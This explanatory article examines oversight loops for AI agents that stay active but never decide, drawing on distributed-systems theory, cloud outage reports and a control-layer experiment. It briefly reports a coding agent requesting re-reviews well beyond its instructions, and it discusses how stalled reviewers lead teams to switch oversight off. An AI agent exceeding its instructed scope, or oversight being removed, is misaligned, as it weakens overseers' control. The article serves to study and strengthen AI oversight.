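# Detecting oversight of AI agents that looks active but makes no progress

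## What does it mean for oversight to be busy but stuck?

An AI agent is software, built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and acts on real files, accounts or machines. Organisations that run agents usually have another program or a person inspect what the agent does and decide whether to accept it. This check can fail by letting something harmful through. It can also fail without letting anything through, if it inspects the same work over and over and never reaches a decision.

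Suppose a coding agent at a software company submits a change to the code that handles refunds. A second language model reviews the change and flags that no test covers a refund of zero. The agent adds the test. The reviewer then flags that the test repeats lines found elsewhere, so the agent moves those lines into a helper function, and the reviewer flags that the helper has no test. The agent has some thirty other changes open, all going through similar cycles of review and revision. The team's dashboard shows 40 reviews an hour, every process running and no errors, but no decisions since Tuesday.

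Each change in this example is in one of six states. It is *submitted* once the agent hands it over and *in review* while the reviewing model reads it. It can then become *approved* or *rejected*, which are both final; *returned*, which sends it back to the agent to revise and resubmit; or *escalated*, which sends it to a named engineer. A change counts as resolved only when the reviewer, or the engineer after an escalation, has approved or rejected it. Escalating a change to a shared inbox that nobody reads doesn't resolve it. Neither does returning it, even when the objection is good, and all 40 of those hourly reviews end in a return.

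### Agents and the loops around them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by the cycle it runs. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. The harness is a natural place for an approval checkpoint because the model's actions go through it.

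An oversight loop is a repeating process that runs on top of the agent's own. Each time, it inspects one item (an action, proposed change or alert) and then approves, rejects, returns or escalates it. Four kinds of oversight loop are common, and a single deployment may use all of them.

An automated monitor watches the agent and raises alerts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, in which auxiliary agents run in parallel with the main agent so that people don't have to rely on the main agent's account of itself. The agent has often already acted by the time anyone looks at an alert.

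A reviewing model reads the agent's finished work. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) cites guidance from the AI company Anthropic that the reviewer should be a second agent with no memory of the change, so that the first agent's reasoning sways it less. The paper also cites the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, whose seven specialised reviewing agents process over 48,000 merge requests (proposed code changes) across 5,169 repositories. People wrote that code, but the volume gives an idea of how much reviewing now happens without a person involved at each step.

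An approval gate pauses an agent before it acts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. Searches and calculations go ahead freely. An email or a file edit goes ahead, but the user is notified and can undo it. A payment or a deletion waits for explicit approval. The guide also recommends that if nobody answers within a set time, the system should repeat the notice, fall back on a safe default or abort. Without such a rule, a gate that requires explicit approval can wait indefinitely.

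Finally, a human queue collects the decisions people have to make, including items that the automated checks escalate. Reid and colleagues point out that agents act faster than their overseers can follow, and that the load compounds as the number of agents grows.

The refund example is invented, but published designs come close to it. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a procedure in which one model reviews code and another, the critic, challenges the review. Work proceeds only if the reviewer finds no flaws on the first pass and the critic agrees at once. Otherwise, the main agent edits the code and a fresh review begins. The rationale is that code that needed any discussion is not ready, which is a defensible quality standard. But the rule doesn't limit the number of rounds, so a reviewer that can always find one more flaw will keep the procedure going indefinitely. According to *Stop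 Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a loop with no stopping rule, no way to detect stagnation and no budget ceiling keeps working on a problem it cannot solve until the money runs out.

A milder problem is that agents can also request more reviews than they need. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), an audit of a coding agent's records, found that the agent called for reviews far more often than its instructions asked. In three projects, re-reviews beyond the instructions used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and 49.8% went to re-reviews that followed a report with no blocking findings. Some re-reviews found blocking problems, so the extra work was not all waste, but the number of reviews was a very poor measure of how much remained to decide.

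### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have had terms for this since the 1970s. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of claim one might want to prove about programs made of several processes running at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Owicki and Lamport (1982), in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, gave the version people usually repeat, which is that something bad never happens and something good eventually does. One of their examples of liveness is that every request for service eventually gets an answer, which is very nearly what the refund team wants from its reviewer.

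Owicki and Lamport also remark that for some programs, especially operating systems, termination is called crashing. An oversight loop is a program of this kind, and it should run for as long as the agent does. The demand for progress therefore applies to each item that enters the loop.

For the refund team, a suitable safety property is that no change reaches the live code without approval, and a suitable liveness property is that every submitted change is eventually resolved. The two differ in what a log can show. One unapproved change in the live code proves that the safety property has failed, and nothing that happens later can undo it. No log of finite length proves that the liveness property has failed, because the very next review might end in a decision. A week of returns is strong grounds for suspicion and still falls short of proof. Teams can escape the difficulty by setting a deadline,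 say a decision within four hours, since a log can show a missed deadline. (Temporal logic, a notation for claims about "always" and "eventually", makes all of these demands exact.)

Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that the definitions of safety and liveness became rigorous only in the mid-1980s, when Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider also showed that every correctness property combines a safety property with a liveness property. Prohibitions are safety properties, and combining any number of them produces only another safety property. A list of things the reviewer must never let through, however long, therefore does not require it to decide anything.

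The extreme case is a gate that returns every change. It is safe, because no unapproved change reaches the live code, but it is useless. A gate that *rejects* every change is just as useless, yet it meets the liveness property above because a rejection, unlike a return, is a decision. To rule out such a gate, the team needs a stronger requirement, such as that the gate eventually approves every sound change.

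Engineers have good reason to build gates that are fail-closed, meaning that they refuse by default whenever evidence is missing or unclear. But if enough of the evidence is unclear, such a gate lets nothing through, which hardly anyone would intend. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a case involving a control layer for coding agents, also called LoopSkill, that lets a job advance only when the identifiers of the task, the code, the report and the review all agree. Its designers tested it on 20 repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, with 30 minutes for each. None of the 19 runs that they could score reached formal completion, although seven had produced a correct fix according to tests that the agents could not see.

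The reasons for refusal were mostly clerical. Six runs failed during set-up, often because identifiers didn't match. Eight failed at the step where the agent's report had to match the stored code in form and identity. Three stalled on a message whose delivery the system could not confirm, until they used up their allowance for repairs, and two broke start-up or access rules. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the identity checks should stay as strict as they are, and that ordinary software should fill in the identifiers, which the language model kept getting wrong.

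An ordinary coding agent without the control layer fixed 14 of the same 20 tasks. That comparison deserves some caution because the experimenters cut their plan from 140 runs to 60 after seeing interim results, and they present the comparison as exploratory. The count of zero completions does not depend on the comparison. The published data also don't show how many bad changes LoopSkill would have let through, so the loss of progress is much clearer than the gain in safety.

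### Livelock and its neighbours

The refund changes are in livelock, meaning that the parts keep acting but never produce the required result. Ho, Smith and Hand (2005), in *On deadlock, livelock, and forward progress*, found that writers had used "livelock" for starvation, for endless execution and for almost any failure of liveness. They proposed "standstill" as a general term for a system that makes no forward progress. Their example of endless execution is a browser that successfully loads two pages over and over because each redirects to the other.

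On a dashboard, an overloaded reviewer can look the same as one caught in circular objections. The entry for *livelock* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes a stage of work that can never finish because its clients keep creating more for it to do. *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1996) studied computers that spent all their time taking in network packets and had none left to deliver them. Those computers recovered once the traffic fell, and a reviewer swamped by resubmissions may also recover if the agent submits less. Fewer submissions would not settle the refund change, because the revisions themselves prompt new objections, and this would continue even if it were the only change in the company.

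Several other conditions also leave a change undecided, and they call for different responses.

| Condition | What happens to the refund change | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| Livelock | The reviewer returns every revision with a new objection | 40 reviews an hour, no decisions |
| Deadlock | The reviewer waits for test results, and the test system waits for the reviewer's approval before it runs | Processes up, no reviews, no decisions |
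| Starvation | The reviewer always takes newer, smaller changes first | Plenty of reviews and plenty of decisions |
| Crash | The reviewing process has died | No reviews, and a process missing |
| Slowness | The reviewer objects nine times in two days, then approves | Steady reviews, late decisions |

In a deadlock, the parts wait for one another and none of them acts. Owicki and Lamport count the absence of deadlock as a safety property because a deadlock is a definite state from which no further progress is possible. A program can check for that state, but livelock has no equivalent. At any moment the refund change is submitted, in review or returned, just as a healthy change would be, and only its history shows that it is stuck.

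Starvation means one item waits forever while the loop resolves others. It doesn't show up in totals or averages, so the team would have to check the age of individual changes. Slowness is the condition most easily confused with livelock, because a change that will be approved on the tenth attempt and one that will never be approved can have identical records on the first afternoon.

### Why a stall matters for oversight

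The harm done by stuck oversight depends largely on whether the agent has to wait for a decision. At an approval gate, the agent waits, so nothing unapproved gets through, but legitimate work is delayed. The refund bug, for example, stays in the live code while its fix circulates without a decision. Behind an automated monitor, the agent usually keeps working. If reviewers keep sending an alert back for more information, the behaviour that triggered it continues, and the stalled review becomes a safety failure.

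People may also respond badly to stalled loops, though this is an inference about likely behaviour, not a measured effect. Reid and colleagues describe decision fatigue, in which repeated requests for approval wear down scrutiny until review becomes reflexive. A stuck loop generates repeated requests, so an engineer who has seen the same alert five times may well leave the sixth unread.

Users also seem likely to push for removing the check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns designers that users who face too many gates will abandon the agent, but they might equally keep using it and get rid of the gates. Someone who has shipped nothing since Tuesday has a fair case for an exemption, and after a few exemptions, for switching the reviewer off. That case is hard to refuse when the reviewer has approved nothing and its objections concern helper functions. Once the team switches it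 off, the next change to the refund code goes live without review.

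## What have stalled control loops in large computer systems looked like?

A control loop is a program that repeatedly compares the state of some machinery with the state it should be in, and acts to correct any difference. Cloud companies depend on these loops to replace failed servers, steer traffic and choose the primary copy of a database. Like the reviewer of the refund code, a control loop can run at full speed without making progress. Operators often publish timelines of their outages, which let readers trace what kept running, what stopped advancing and what ended the stall.

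The stalls differ in what would free them. In livelock in the strict sense, the parts of the system keep undoing one another's steps, without a long queue. In an overload collapse, so much work has piled up that the system spends its time on work it will discard or repeat, and cutting the load usually frees it. In a blocked state, no step the software can take makes progress, and only a change from outside can free it. Real incidents mix these types, and engineers often call overload "livelock" too.

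### Receive livelock

The simplest case is the overloaded computers that Mogul and Ramakrishnan studied in 1996, whose performance they measured and plotted. The test machine was a router, which takes packets from one network and forwards them to another. Each arriving packet interrupted the processor, and handling interrupts took priority over all other work, including forwarding. This rule made sense in the early 1980s, when network cards had so little memory that the machine might lose the next packet if it didn't promptly collect the one before.

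With a firewall program running, the router performed poorly above 2,000 packets a second and forwarded nothing at about 6,000. Without the firewall, forwarding peaked at 4,700 a second. Past its peak, the router forwarded fewer packets as more arrived, because collecting each new packet used up the processor time needed to forward an earlier one. A well-designed router would have kept forwarding at its best rate and dropped the excess. With the firewall running at 6,000 packets a second, the router was collecting packets, trying to add them to a full queue and discarding them, so a count of packets received would have been high even though none were being forwarded.

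Preventing the stall took several attempts. Mogul and Ramakrishnan first moved most of the work from the interrupt handler to a routine that gave each task a turn. With no limit on the length of a turn, throughput still fell almost to zero, because the input task never finished its turn and packets now piled up at the output. Limiting each turn to 10 to 20 packets fixed this. The firewall then needed a separate fix, which stopped input when its queue was 75% full and resumed it at 25%. Even then, the router could forward packets at full speed while an ordinary program on the same machine made no measurable progress, so they capped the share of processor time that packet processing could use.

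Their general rule was that a system should refuse work early if it has to refuse it at all, and finish whatever it accepts. A reviewing model breaks this rule if it starts on every new submission while half-reviewed changes go stale.

### Retries that outlast their cause

Receive livelock ends when the traffic drops. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) described a worse pattern, in which the system stays down after the original problem has gone. At first the system works but has little margin. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, then makes it fail, and a self-sustaining loop keeps it from recovering.

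*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the lack of margin with a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache in front of it that answers 90% of requests, the pair can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Operators accept this risk because always running with a large margin is expensive.

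The most common self-sustaining loop is the retry. A client resends a request that isn't answered in time, which helps if the message was lost but makes things worse if the server's queue is full. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that could handle an average of 10 requests a second. Clients sent 9.5 requests a second, waited nine seconds for an answer and retried up to three times. The researchers raised the rate to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to 9.5. The server had enough capacity for that rate, but its queue was still full 600 seconds later.

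With 100 requests in the queue, a new one waits about ten seconds, but the client waits only nine before resending. By the time the server gets to a request, the client has already sent another copy, which the server will also have to process. The server is therefore fully busy but does almost no useful work. When Alvaro and colleagues limited new requests to 8 a second after the burst, the queue drained quickly.

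*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the same failure to a few lines of algebra. In its model, a server handles three requests per round. After a single burst of ten requests, the server clears three each round while timeouts add three copies back, and this continues forever even if no client sends anything new. A throughput graph would show a steady three requests per round, the same as for a healthy server at full capacity.

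They also proved that a system of the kind they model can have such a failure only if it contains a feedback cycle, meaning some quantity that depends on its own earlier value. Not every system with a feedback cycle can fail this way. An ordinary queue has one, since its length depends on its length a moment ago, and it still drains. A designer can rule out metastable failure by showing that a system has no feedback cycle, but this method doesn't work for an oversight loop that returns work for revision, because sending the revised work back for review creates a cycle.

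Huang and colleagues found 21 of these failures in public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. The search covered more than 600 reports, according to slides on the study (Huang, 2022). Retries sustained over half of the failures. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or a latent bug, made up about 45% of the triggers, and load spikes were involved in about 35% of incidents. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, but one at IBM lasted over three days. Operators recovered by directly shedding load in more than 55% of cases.

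These numbers don't give a rate for all systems, because companies tend to write public reports about their worst outages, and the researchers had to use their judgement where a report lacked detail. The study does show that metastable failures account for a good share of severe outages, including at least four of the 15 major ones at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade. The idea is older than the name, and Brooker (2021), in a largely admiring review of the Bronson paper, complained that the paper overstated its novelty, since the problem is well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

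### A database that could not accept its own rescue

One of those AWS outages shows how a cautious rule can feed a retry loop. DynamoDB, an AWS database service, spreads its data over many storage servers. Each server periodically checks with a central service which data it should hold. If it gets no answer within a time limit, it stops accepting customers' requests and retries the check. This fail-closed behaviour is right for a single server.

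AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an outage on 20 September 2015. Servers had to fetch lists of their data from a central service within a time limit. A new feature had made the lists much longer, so some responses already took nearly the whole limit. At 2:19 AM a brief network fault made many servers request their lists at once. The central service slowed down and its responses missed the limit, so the servers stopped taking customers' requests and requested their lists again. Servers that the network fault had not affected then failed their routine renewals and stopped taking requests too. By 2:37 AM about 55% of customers' requests were failing.

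Many renewals were succeeding all this time, but servers were dropping out again after they recovered. A graph of successful renewals could therefore have looked encouraging even though the more important measure, the number of servers fit to take requests, wasn't improving.

Engineers tried to add capacity to the central service but couldn't, because it was too overloaded to process their commands. At 5:06 AM they paused the servers' requests, which cut the retries and let the commands through. Most customers were back to normal by 7:10 AM. The failed attempt to add capacity is probably the most useful detail of this overload collapse for anyone designing oversight of agents. If an engineer can overrule a stuck reviewer only by submitting a request to the same reviewer, the override will get stuck too.

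The recovery was also incomplete for a few customers. The next day, the overall error rate was between 0.15% and 0.25%, slightly above normal but too low to worry anyone. That average hid a case of starvation, in which some customers' tables were stuck halfway through an update or deletion because one part of the central service was still not taking its full share of traffic. AWS admitted that it had been slow to see how unevenly the errors were spread across customers.

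### AWS, 19 to 20 October 2025

Ten years later, a failure in the same database service set off a chain of different kinds of stalls. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* gives a timeline for each, in Pacific time.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. An AWS component called the Planner regularly writes a plan listing which addresses belong to which name. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, independently apply the latest plan. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

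That night one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them and began deleting old plans. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because the check it had made at the start was out of date. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and this removed every address for the service in the region.

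The deletion, at 11:48 PM, also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying further plans. Retrying would not have helped, so this was a blocked state. It differs from a deadlock because the components lacked a valid starting point and weren't waiting for one another. Engineers traced the outage to DNS by 12:38 AM and had restored the records by 2:25 AM.

AWS rents out virtual machines that run on a large fleet of physical servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each server and has to renew it every few minutes by checking the server's state. A server without a lease cannot host new virtual machines. The checks depend on the DynamoDB database, so leases across the fleet slowly ran out during its outage.

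When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to renew all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the manager queued more attempts to replace them. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says the manager could make no forward progress. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but customers who tried to start new ones got insufficient capacity errors because the physical servers, though present, lacked leases.

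AWS had no recovery procedure for this situation. After several other attempts, engineers throttled incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted selected hosts of the lease manager, which freed the manager by emptying their queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease. The manager had stayed stuck for almost two hours after its original problem was over, which fits the definition of a metastable failure.

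The backlog then reached Network Manager, the next program in the chain, which sends network settings to new virtual machines. Network Manager began falling behind at 6:21 AM, but it kept working through the backlog and was back to normal by 10:36 AM. A customer waiting for a working machine during those hours would have had a hard time telling this delay from the earlier stall.

A load balancer shares traffic among many machines, and a separate system checks their health and takes unhealthy ones out of service. New machines were joining before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed on machines that had nothing wrong with them. The system would remove a machine, then return it when the next check passed. This repeated switching put more load on the checking system and delayed other checks. The delays triggered an automatic response that took capacity in whole data-centre zones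 out of service.

Customers saw connection errors from 5:30 AM, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers disabled the automatic removal of capacity, which returned all healthy machines to service, and they re-enabled it at 2:09 PM. Throughout, the checking system had kept making decisions and soon reversing them. Of the night's failures, this was the closest to livelock in the strict sense, though network settings that arrived late caused the first wrong results and overload made them worse.

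Ending this stall meant suspending a safety mechanism for four and a half hours, during which a real failure would not have triggered the automatic response. The equivalent in AI oversight is switching off a reviewer that keeps reversing its own decisions, which carries the same kind of risk.

AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also planned to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove and to throttle incoming work based on queue length. It was building tests of the lease manager's recovery process to add to its existing large-scale tests. A loop that handles normal work at full scale may never have had to restart from nothing at that scale, and an ordinary load test won't show whether it can.

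Some items stayed stuck well after the loops recovered. Clusters of Redshift, a data-analysis service, had been waiting for replacement machines in a "modifying" state, in which they could not process queries. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 PM on 20 October, but its operators didn't finish freeing those clusters until 4:05 AM the next day.

### Repairs that undo one another

Overload was at least visible in the AWS cases. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a large gaming platform's internal post-mortem to analyse an incident in which queues and lost messages played no part.

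A program called the cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of machines active. Each active machine sent it a heartbeat, a regular signal that a process is running. If the heartbeats stopped, the manager treated the machine as crashed, put it to sleep and woke an idle one to replace it. This design failed because of two details that nobody had connected. A machine with too much work could be too busy to send its heartbeat, and waking a machine took much longer than putting one to sleep.

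After several machines crashed, the remaining ones had more work and began missing heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep and requested replacements. Because most of the other machines were asleep, the replacements took on too much work and missed their own heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep too. The number of active machines kept swinging up and down even after the crashed machines had recovered.

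This is a fairly pure case of livelock. The platform had enough working machines, and every command the manager gave was reasonable on the assumption that a missing heartbeat meant a crash. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that such failures come from parts that would each be stable alone but destabilize one another when combined. The refund reviewer and its coding agent also fit that description, since each objection is reasonable and each revision answers it.

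They propose changing the order of actions so that steps that restore stability go first, while steps that disturb it are tentative and wait. In the gaming case, the manager would hold back its sleep commands until the replacements were running. If the missing heartbeats then resumed, it could drop the sleep commands. They designed such a manager and proved that it settles, on the simplifying assumption that overload ends as soon as enough machines are active. The same principle suggests that a server in a retry storm should answer original requests before retries.

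Their approach can also expose the danger in advance. In a model with 40 machines, 1,000 simulated runs took about three minutes and made the oscillation obvious. But a model contains only what its designers thought to include, and few people who design load balancers would think to include room temperature. The same paper describes an incident that began when air conditioning failed and a processor overheated. A thermal manager put the machine to sleep, a load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, and the extra work kept it hot.

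### Cloudflare's six minutes

In *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, Lianza and Snook explain how a livelock of about six minutes at Cloudflare on 2 November 2020 led to an outage of six hours and 33 minutes.

Cloudflare kept critical records in etcd, a storage system that holds identical copies on several machines, or nodes. Under a protocol called Raft, one node is the leader, and all changes go through it. A node that stops receiving the leader's heartbeats starts an election, and a node needs votes from a majority to win. Each election begins a new numbered term, and a leader that receives a higher term number steps down. The cluster cannot store anything new during an election.

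At 14:43 UTC a network switch partly failed. It answered some traffic and dropped the rest, so the servers attached to it did not switch to the spare. Alerts reported that the switch was unreachable, but the etcd nodes received no such signal. Node 1 could no longer reach the leader, node 3, while node 2 could still reach both. Node 1 called an election and voted for itself, node 2 voted for node 3, and node 1 called another election. The cluster stayed read-only until the switch recovered by itself, six minutes after it had failed.

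This was also livelock in the strict sense. The nodes were exchanging messages and voting, and none of them was overloaded, but the cluster could not accept any changes.

The long outage began when a different control loop reacted to the short one. Two database clusters used etcd to record that their main database was healthy. They couldn't do this while etcd was read-only, so at 14:45 an automatic system promoted a standby in each cluster. Because of a separate defect, every promotion forced a rebuild of all the other copies. One of the databases handled authentication, including logins, and was too busy to run well without a second copy. The success rate of Cloudflare's API sometimes fell to 75%, and its dashboard became up to 80 times slower. The first rebuilt copy came online at 21:20.

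Both original databases had been healthy. Cloudflare had been proud of how fast it could promote a standby, but Lianza and Snook concede that for at least one database, doing so may have caused more harm than the problem it was meant to fix. The company made promotion slower to trigger.

The title called the failure a Byzantine fault, in which parts of a system give conflicting information. After readers objected, a postscript accepted that "omission fault" was a better term, because the problem was missing messages. The distinction matters in practice because systems can tolerate omission faults with much simpler measures than the elaborate protocols needed for Byzantine faults.

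### What Raft promises

Some of those measures already existed. Petrenko, in *Raft (not)almighty*, writes as a developer of the database Tarantool and walks through the problem with three nodes. A is the leader, and the link between A and C breaks. C hears no heartbeats, so it starts a new term and asks B for its vote. B passes the new term on to A, which steps down, and B may vote for C. Now A hears no heartbeats from C, and the same thing happens in reverse. Leadership passes back and forth about once per timeout, and each leader loses office before it can store anything. (Lianza and Snook describe tied votes, which is a slightly different pattern with the same effect.)

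Petrenko points out that Raft's guarantee holds throughout. The nodes will elect a leader if most of them are working and connected, and here they do so repeatedly. But Raft doesn't guarantee that a leader lasts long enough to be useful. The system met its liveness property, but that was the wrong property to require. A team that requires only that every change eventually gets a review could make the same mistake.

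A system needs both of the two standard remedies. The first, PreVote, is a trial vote in which a node asks whether the others would support it before the real vote. Any node that still hears from the current leader declines or ignores the request, so C could not have unseated A.

PreVote alone can replace the livelock with a blocked state. In Petrenko's five-node example, one node has crashed and the leader can reach only one other. Without a majority, the leader can't store anything. But the node it can reach still receives heartbeats and therefore doesn't support an election, so the leader can't be replaced. CheckQuorum, the other remedy, makes a leader step down once it loses contact with the majority.

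In a December 2020 note in *Pre-voting in distributed consensus*, davecturner insists that these features are not optional, because Raft doesn't work without them, and adds that at least one major implementation still got this wrong by default.

The same balance appears in Paxos, an older family of rules for reaching agreement. To become leader, a node first sends out a numbered "prepare" message, and the others promise to ignore any lower number. Only then can it propose a value. If a rival sends a higher number in between, the others reject the first node's proposal. The first node then has to start again with an even higher number, which blocks the rival in turn. Two nodes can go on like this indefinitely. As davecturner puts it, too few prepare messages can lead to deadlock and too many to livelock.

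The usual remedy is for each node to wait a random time before trying again, and to wait longer after each failure. Eventually one of them goes long enough without interference to finish. The randomness matters because no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one node may crash. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this, and Liang, Jabrayilov and colleagues (2025), in *HoliPaxos*, trace these contests to their theorem.

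Liang and colleagues blame the practical failures on add-on detectors that check whether a leader is alive but not whether it can do its job. In their own design, HoliPaxos, each heartbeat carries the number under which the leader was elected. A node that has seen a higher number rejects the heartbeat, and the old leader steps down. When nodes keep displacing one another, the system makes them wait longer before trying again, which gives another node a chance to take over.

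### Which signals would have come first?

In most of these cases, exposing the stall would have required a different measurement from the one that showed activity. The alarms in the last column below are inferred from the mechanisms, and none of the operators reported having one at the time.

| Case | Kind of stall | What stayed busy | Earliest telling signal (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, 1996 | Overload collapse | Collecting packets | Packets forwarded fall while packets received rise |
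| DynamoDB, 2015 | Overload collapse, sustained by retries | Requests to confirm data lists | The slowest answers creep towards the time limit, before any outage |
| AWS address records, 2025 | Blocked state | Before the block, writing and applying plans | The plan in force is older than the one it replaced |
| AWS lease manager, 2025 | Overload collapse, sustained by retries | Attempts to renew leases | Attempts climb while the number of servers with a lease stays flat |
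| AWS health checks, 2025 | Repeated reversals, close to livelock, with overload | Removing and restoring machines | The same machine changes status several times in a few minutes |
| Gaming platform | Livelock | Sleep and wake commands | Wake commands keep coming while the number of active machines never settles |
| Cloudflare's etcd, 2020 | Livelock | Elections | The term number rises while the cluster stores nothing new |
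| Leader without a majority (Petrenko's example) | Blocked state | Heartbeats | Heartbeats arrive while the time since the last stored change keeps growing |

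## How often do AI agents and their reviewers get stuck?

Nobody seems to have published a rate at which the oversight loops around AI agents stall. The evidence consists of a few small experiments, a large collection of users' complaints and some anecdotes. Most of it concerns agents that get stuck in their own work, rather than stuck reviewers. Stuck reviewers are arguably the more serious problem, because there may be nothing in place to stop a reviewer the way a reviewer can stop an agent.

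### Nineteen unfinished runs

The most detailed experiment tested LoopSkill, the fail-closed control layer under which no coding job reached formal completion. LoopSkill splits each job among several language-model roles. A controller picks the task and prepares a dispatch, which a worker must verify before editing any code. When the worker finishes, the system captures the complete change and computes its digest, a short code that would be different if even one character of the change were different. The worker's report must cite the correct digest. An independent reviewer then receives a separate dispatch and files a report that must pass the same kind of check. Finally, the system needs confirmation that the timer keeping the job going is off. Only the State Gateway, a piece of ordinary software, can record a step as done.

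Zhao and colleagues ran the same 20 tasks under three arrangements, with 30 minutes for each run. A plain coding agent fixed 14 of 20. An agent with an independent reviewer, but no control layer, fixed 11 of 19. The full LoopSkill system fixed 7 of 19 and formally completed none. (The last two arrangements each lost a run from the scoring because the agent had been exposed to an earlier solution or to private material.)

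On the 18 tasks scored for both LoopSkill and the reviewer-only arrangement, the reviewer-only arrangement solved four that LoopSkill missed, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally good, a split that lopsided would still come up by chance about one time in eight. The plain agent solved six tasks that LoopSkill missed, again with none the other way, which would come up by chance about one time in thirty. LoopSkill's agents failed to get correct patches accepted and also wrote fewer of them, possibly because LoopSkill's extra steps used up part of each run's 30 minutes.

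Zhao and colleagues also published the final label of each of the 19 LoopSkill runs. Within the four groups of failures, these labels roughly separate refusals from stalls. The separation below is an inference, because a label doesn't record how many attempts came before it.

| Where the run failed | Runs | Refused or stopped outright | Waited until a limit expired | Ended during repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
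| Set-up and identity | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Matching the report to the code | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Confirming that a message arrived | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Start-up and access rules | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 19 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Ten runs ended in a refusal or a forced stop. These runs failed to progress, but the system wasn't busy, and each run left a reason that an engineer could read.

Five runs ended in a wait. Three were the runs with an unconfirmed message. LoopSkill forbids resending such a message, because a second copy might start the same work again, so it could only keep checking. This is closer to the blocked state of the AWS address records than to livelock. The other two runs timed out while an identifier was still passing through the system.

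The remaining four runs most closely resemble the refund team's trouble. In each, the check rejected the agent's report and the run went into repair. Three used up their allowance for repairs, and one ended with a repair still outstanding. So at most four of the 19 failures were livelocks, even though no run in the experiment completed. A longer time limit might have helped some of the nine runs that ended in waits or repairs to finish, but it would probably have done little for the ten refusals.

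No run is labeled as having failed because the reviewer kept objecting. In the setup without the control layer, the reviewer could return the work only once, so an endless exchange was impossible. LoopSkill therefore provides good evidence about strict gates but almost none about indecisive reviewers.

The result also comes from one version of one system, on short repair tasks, in a study that its experimenters cut down after seeing interim results. Zero completions out of 19 doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the rate were 15%, 19 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, so the data rule out only rates above roughly 15% at the 95% confidence level. (The exact bound is 14.6%, the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^19 = 0.05.) A control layer that completed 15% of jobs would still be unusable for most purposes.

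### Strict gates in series

Each of LoopSkill's checks is reasonable alone, but Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the failure to their combination. If a legitimate run has to pass *n* checks, and each independently passes a share *p* of legitimate runs, then the share that passes all of them is *pⁿ*.

LoopSkill's published checklist for an acceptable result has twelve items. Nobody measured how often runs pass each one, but if legitimate runs had an independent 90% chance of passing each item, about 28% would pass all twelve (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28) and 72% would fail at least one. For 90% of legitimate runs to pass all twelve, each item would need a pass rate of about 99.1%.

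LoopSkill completed none of its 19 runs, which is worse than the 90% example. At that example's 28% completion rate, about five runs would be expected to finish, and the chance of none finishing is about 1 in 500. Either LoopSkill's gates passed far fewer than 90% of runs on average, or a few gates stopped nearly every run. Failures were concentrated in set-up and in matching reports to code, which suggests that a few gates stopped most of the runs.

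The calculation holds only if the gates are independent, and real gates usually aren't. An agent that copies one identifier correctly will probably copy the next one correctly too, so the share that gets through all twelve is higher than calculated. The calculation is still useful because teams tend to add and judge gates one at a time, and how much another gate lowers that share depends on how many there are already.

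With the same numbers, an oversight loop that returns failed work can appear to be in livelock. If every resubmission must pass all twelve gates again, a sound change needs about 3.5 submissions on average, so the gates do about 3.5 times the work they would if sound changes passed the first time. About 4% of sound changes fail ten times in a row. Someone reading the record of one of these changes would see ten returns, often for different reasons, and might conclude that the reviewer and the agent were stuck in circular objections.

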